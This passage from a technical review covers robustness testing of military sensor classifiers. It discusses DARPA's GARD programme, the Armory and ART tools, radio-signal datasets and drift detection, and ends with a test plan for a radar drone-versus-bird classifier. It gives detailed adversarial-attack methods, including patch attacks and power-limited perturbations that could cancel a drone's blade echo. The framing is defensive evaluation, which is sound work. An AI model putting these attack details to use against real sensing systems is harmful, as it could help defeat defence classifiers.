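From about 2020, DARPA ran a research programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks, and GARD aimed to defend against broad categories of attack (DARPA, *GARD*). DARPA (2021) released the programme's results to the public, including Armory, a test bed that uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) to run the same attacks on different defences.

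Armory organises tests into scenarios, each with a dataset, a network, an attacker and a measure of success. Most scenarios use photographs, video or speech. In one, the network classifies satellite images from the So2Sat dataset into 17 types of land or building development. Each example pairs a radar image with an optical image of the same place. Separate sub-networks process the two images, and the last layer combines their results.

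The attacker could alter only one of the two images, and only within a patch of limited size. Armory's *Scenarios* reports these results for 1,000 test examples.

| Altered image | Patch size (% of image) | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Before attack, with JPEG compression (%) | Under attack, with JPEG compression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 5 | 58.3 | 0 | 55.6 | 0 |
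| Optical | 5 | 58.3 | 0 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Either | 10 or 15 | 58.3 | 0 | 55.6 | 0 |

A second sensor therefore gave no protection, even though the attacker never altered its data. This network merges the two sets of features without checking whether the sensors agree, so a large enough error from one sub-network can outweigh anything the other contributes. The maritime system of Walter and colleagues did check for agreement.

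JPEG compression reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 2.7 percentage points and stopped none of the attacks. Compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice in photographs, but the changes inside the patch could be as large as the data format allowed.

The test is less informative about radar than it appears from the figures. The attack directly edited the finished data in the radar channels, which hold the real and imaginary parts of the echoes. So2Sat's images measure 32 by 32 pixels and each pixel covers 10 m by 10 m, so 5% of an image is about 51 pixels. An opponent would have to control the radar echo from an area roughly 70 m by 70 m. Because the score was zero at every patch size, the test also cannot be used to compare the two sensors or rank defences. Patches of one to ten pixels would have been more useful.

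Armory's speech recognition scenario is a better model for radio tests because it limits the perturbation by its power relative to the signal. In Armory's reported results, a PGD attack 40 dB below the speech raised the share of wrongly transcribed words from 10% to 33%. When the test included a second sound path with echoes, the share rose from 13% to 38%. A tester could replace the speech with I/Q samples and the room echoes with a radio channel, and keep the rest of the design.

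GARD has ended, and its version of Armory is no longer maintained. The developer, Two Six Technologies, directs users to a successor, armory-library, which JATIC has helped to fund. According to the developer's description in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, the successor specialises in attacks that alter the inputs to a trained model, and it loads datasets for image classification and object detection.

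As of September 2025, Ecosyste.ms showed no release of the successor since June 2024 and no change to its code since mid-July 2025. The last change to the original Armory was in January 2024. Anyone repeating the So2Sat test will probably need to run the old software or rebuild the scenario from its description.

### Tools for radio signals and sensor streams

TorchSig is an open-source toolkit for machine learning on radio signals. It generates synthetic signals with many kinds of modulation and can add noise, frequency offsets, fading and other real-world effects. Its developers introduced it in 2022 together with Sig53, a dataset of five million synthetic signals of 53 types. TorchSig is mainly useful for testing robustness to ordinary changes in conditions. To test robustness to attacks, a developer can generate signals with TorchSig and attack the classifier with ART.

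Users need to know how a file of I/Q samples was recorded before they can use it. The Signal Metadata Format (SigMF) stores this information in a small text file beside the recording. The text file gives the sampling rate, centre frequency and number format, and can label the part of the recording that contains a particular signal. The US telecommunications agency NTIA has published extensions for describing the sensor, transmitter and surroundings.

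Those extra fields matter for robustness because a tester must know which receiver made each recording to find out whether a classifier works with an unfamiliar one. Testers cannot check this with the simulated signals in RadioML 2016.10A. Outside RadioML, they can find measured signals in CorteXforge or in RF Data Factory, a collection of 38 open datasets funded by the US National Science Foundation.

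Drift detectors look for distribution shift after deployment. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* page describes the usual method, in which the detector learns what the training data look like and then tests whether each new batch comes from the same distribution. For a continuous stream, a tester can use ADWIN, which is in the Python library River. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and discards the older part when its average differs from that of the newer part by more than chance would explain. It follows one number at a time, such as a sensor reading or a classifier's confidence.

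Successive readings resemble each other, and this can cause false alarms. If each reading has a correlation of ρ with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily over time, the average of N readings is only as reliable as the average of about

N · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent readings. With ρ = 0.9, 1,000 readings are worth about 53. A detector that treats them as 1,000 independent values will report drift far too often, so the tester should set its threshold using long recordings of normal operation. A change in the average may also be harmless. An engine's temperature rises when the pilot asks for more power.

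Testers depend on code from individual studies for attacks that follow radar physics. Peng and colleagues published the code for their work on surrogate models trained with simulated SAR images, and Li and colleagues published theirs for measuring how much a network relies on clutter. Such code lets others repeat an experiment exactly, but it is usually written for one dataset and one input size, and nobody has promised to maintain it.

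### MITRE's experience with radio data

*Data Collection, Standardization, and Public Access* (Watson, 2026) describes what the US research organisation MITRE learned from over a decade of work on radio data. In 2018, MITRE supported a US Army competition on modulation classification with 40 terabytes of synthetic signals of 24 types, the largest open synthetic radio dataset at the time. MITRE found that models trained on synthetic signals transferred poorly to real ones, and that distributing the data was harder than the machine learning.

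Watson now considers annotation the main bottleneck. Organisations can generate enormous amounts of radio data but cannot label them consistently at the same scale. A label such as "drone" may come from a flight log, an operator's judgement or another classifier, and these sources are not equally reliable. Watson proposes marking each label as full, partial, estimated or unknown. A tester could then see whether a classifier's apparent errors are concentrated among the doubtful labels. If they are, some may be mistakes in the labels.

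MITRE's annotation scheme has three levels: the physical source, the signal it sends, and the energy the receiver observed at a particular time and frequency. Labelling these separately makes it easier to find the cause of a classifier's errors when several things go wrong at once. The cause is probably the source if the classifier fails on one transmitter in all conditions, and probably reception if it fails on many transmitters when the channel is poor.

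Watson also wants each dataset to keep an unbroken record from the sensor to the training split, with every processing step saved as a new version. This is useful because a developer who receives only centred and trimmed recordings cannot test whether the classifier depends on the centring, and Camus and colleagues found the offset very damaging in SAR images.

These lessons come from one organisation's experience, and the talk doesn't report how much accuracy is lost between synthetic and real signals. But the conclusion is consistent with Camus and colleagues' tests of simulated SAR images.

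### Work in Britain, the Netherlands and NATO

Outside the United States, the public evidence consists mainly of policy documents and individual studies. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in 2024, before its call for systems that detect sensor deception. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, ran the experiment that identified most MSTAR vehicles from their radar shadows alone. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 calls for a network of facilities to test AI across the alliance. None of these comes with public test software comparable to HEART. The US also has official guidance for testers in the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering.

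### Which tool for which data

| Data | Attack | Ordinary changes | Certificate | Drift | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR images | ART or HEART for pixel edits; code from single studies for other attacks | NRTK, designed for camera images | ART's randomised smoothing | DataEval | MSTAR, SAMPLE, ATRNet-STAR, OpenSARShip, So2Sat |
| Micro-Doppler | ART, after the tester adds the signal processing | Tester's own code | ART's randomised smoothing | DataEval, probably on the network's internal features | Mostly human activities |
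| I/Q samples | ART, with I and Q as separate channels | TorchSig | ART's randomised smoothing | ADWIN on signal power or confidence | RadioML, Sig53, CorteXforge, RF Data Factory |
| Other sensor streams | ART, with limits on each reading or on Euclidean distance | Tester's own code | ART's randomised smoothing | ADWIN on each channel | UCR archive |

The certificate column looks complete only because randomised smoothing works on any array, but the method's Euclidean guarantee does not suit delays or added reflectors. The table also lists uses that require adapting a tool, which for radar usually means some programming.

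### A test plan for a drone classifier

Suppose a developer has a network that distinguishes small drones from birds by their micro-Doppler signatures. An X-band radar sends 12,000 pulses a second at each object, separates the object's echo by range, and records one I/Q sample per pulse. Software turns 2,048 samples into a spectrogram, using windows of 128 samples that start 16 samples apart. The network labels the spectrogram "drone" or "bird".

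Robustness tests should include the signal processing, so the tester should attack the I/Q samples rather than the spectrogram. The spectrogram has 15,488 values (128 frequencies by 121 time steps), but they are all computed from 4,096 numbers (2,048 I/Q pairs), and each sample contributes to as many as eight neighbouring time steps. An attack that edits the spectrogram's values separately will therefore nearly always produce a spectrogram that no radar signal could create. CERN's tests of its collimator network showed that this kind of mistake can badly distort a score.

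The system to test is f(S(x)), where x is the recording, S is the signal processing and f is the network. The tester can write S in PyTorch, whose Fourier transforms provide gradients, and give ART the combination as a single model. Developers usually take the logarithm of the spectrogram, and the gradient of a logarithm becomes very large near zero. Adding a small constant before taking the logarithm prevents this, but the constant should be the one the real system uses. Before any attack, the tester should run the same recordings through the real software and the PyTorch version and confirm that the spectrograms match.

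Some processing steps, such as a threshold that deletes weak echoes, have no useful gradient. The tester can replace such a step with a smooth approximation while searching for a perturbation, but should always score the perturbation on the real software. If the system also cleans its input or detects attacks, the test should include those parts too.

**Set the limit in signal power.** For a perturbation δ, the ratio of its power to the echo's power, in decibels, is

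R = 10 log₁₀(Σ|δₙ|² / Σ|xₙ|²)

ART takes a Euclidean size, ε = ‖x‖ · 10^(R/20). If the tester scales each recording to an average power of 1, ‖x‖ is √2,048, or about 45.3.

| Limit R | Perturbation's share of the echo's power | Euclidean size ε |
|---|---|---|
| −40 dB | 0.01% | 0.45 |
| −30 dB | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| −20 dB | 1% | 4.5 |
| −10 dB | 10% | 14.3 |

The total echo can be a misleading reference because the drone's body produces most of it. Suppose the echo from the blades is 20 dB weaker than the echo from the body. A perturbation at −20 dB is then as strong as the blade echo and could cancel it completely. The remaining signal would lack the evidence of a drone, so no network could be expected to find it. The tester should therefore measure the blade echo separately, by filtering out the body, and concentrate on perturbations well below it. In this example, −30 dB is a reasonable upper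 limit for judging the network, since stronger perturbations test the radar instead.

Every attack also needs a control that uses random noise of the same power. A well-chosen perturbation of 4,096 numbers could do as much damage as random noise 36 dB stronger, according to the earlier estimate for a linear network. The real advantage may be much smaller and is worth reporting in decibels. If noise of the same power does almost as much damage as the attack, the developer's problem is handling weak echoes, and adversarial training is unlikely to be the best remedy.

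**Add time shifts and noise.** To find a perturbation that does not have to line up exactly with the recording, the tester should maximise the average loss over K random conditions:

(1/K) · Σₖ L(f(S(x + exp(jθₖ) · shift(δ, τₖ) + nₖ)), y)

Here τₖ is a random delay, θₖ a random phase and nₖ random noise. The tester should then score the perturbation on delays, phases and noise that the search did not use. An attack that works only without these random changes still reveals a weakness, but an opponent would struggle to exploit it.

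A second set of tests should apply the same changes without an attacker. The recording can start late, the noise can be stronger, and the object can fly faster or slower, which moves the whole signature along the velocity axis. Speed should not change this classifier's answer, since it does not change what the object is. The signature of very fast blades can also wrap around, because at 12,000 pulses a second the radar can distinguish Doppler shifts only between −6,000 and +6,000 Hz, and anything beyond that range reappears at the opposite edge of the spectrogram. For example, a drone flying towards the radar at 20 metres per second adds about 1,300 Hz to its blades' 5,000 Hz, which takes the total past the 6,000 Hz limit.

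The length of the recording also matters. Two of Gong and colleagues' radars kept their beams on a drone for 89 and 2.7 milliseconds. At this pulse rate, those times would give about 1,070 and 32 samples, and 32 samples do not fill one window. A classifier tested only on full recordings may be useless on a radar that has to search the whole sky.

A random split would put near-copies from one flight in both the training and test sets, as in ATRNet-STAR, so the tester should hold out whole recording sites. With six sites, the developer trains on five and tests on the sixth, and repeats this until each site has been the test site once. The report should give the worst site's result along with the average. If the system will encounter new drone models or new individual drones, the tester should hold those out in the same way.

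A simple check can show whether the network might be recognising the recording site instead of the object. While the radar records a drone or a bird, it also records empty air and ground at neighbouring ranges. The tester labels these empty recordings with the name of the nearby object and trains a copy of the network on them. If the copy can tell "drone" from "bird" much better than chance on new empty recordings from the same sites, the background partly reveals the label, perhaps because the team flew its drones at an airfield and recorded its birds on the coast. Echoes from a strong target can leak into neighbouring ranges, so the empty recordings should come from several range cells away from the target.

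SigMF files can store the site, the radar, the drone and how certain the label is, which is the information needed for all of these splits. Recording this during the flights is much easier than reconstructing it a year later.

**Count flights, not spectrograms.** Ten flights might provide 5,000 spectrograms, but those from one flight share the same drone, weather and background. If the system misses none of the drones in n independent flights, the highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

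1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector misses none of its test flights, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 26% for ten flights and 4.9% for 60. These bounds apply only to flights like the ones in the test. A developer who needs to show a miss rate below 5% at an unfamiliar site therefore needs about 60 flights without a miss, preferably spread over many sites. This number stays the same however many spectrograms each flight produces.
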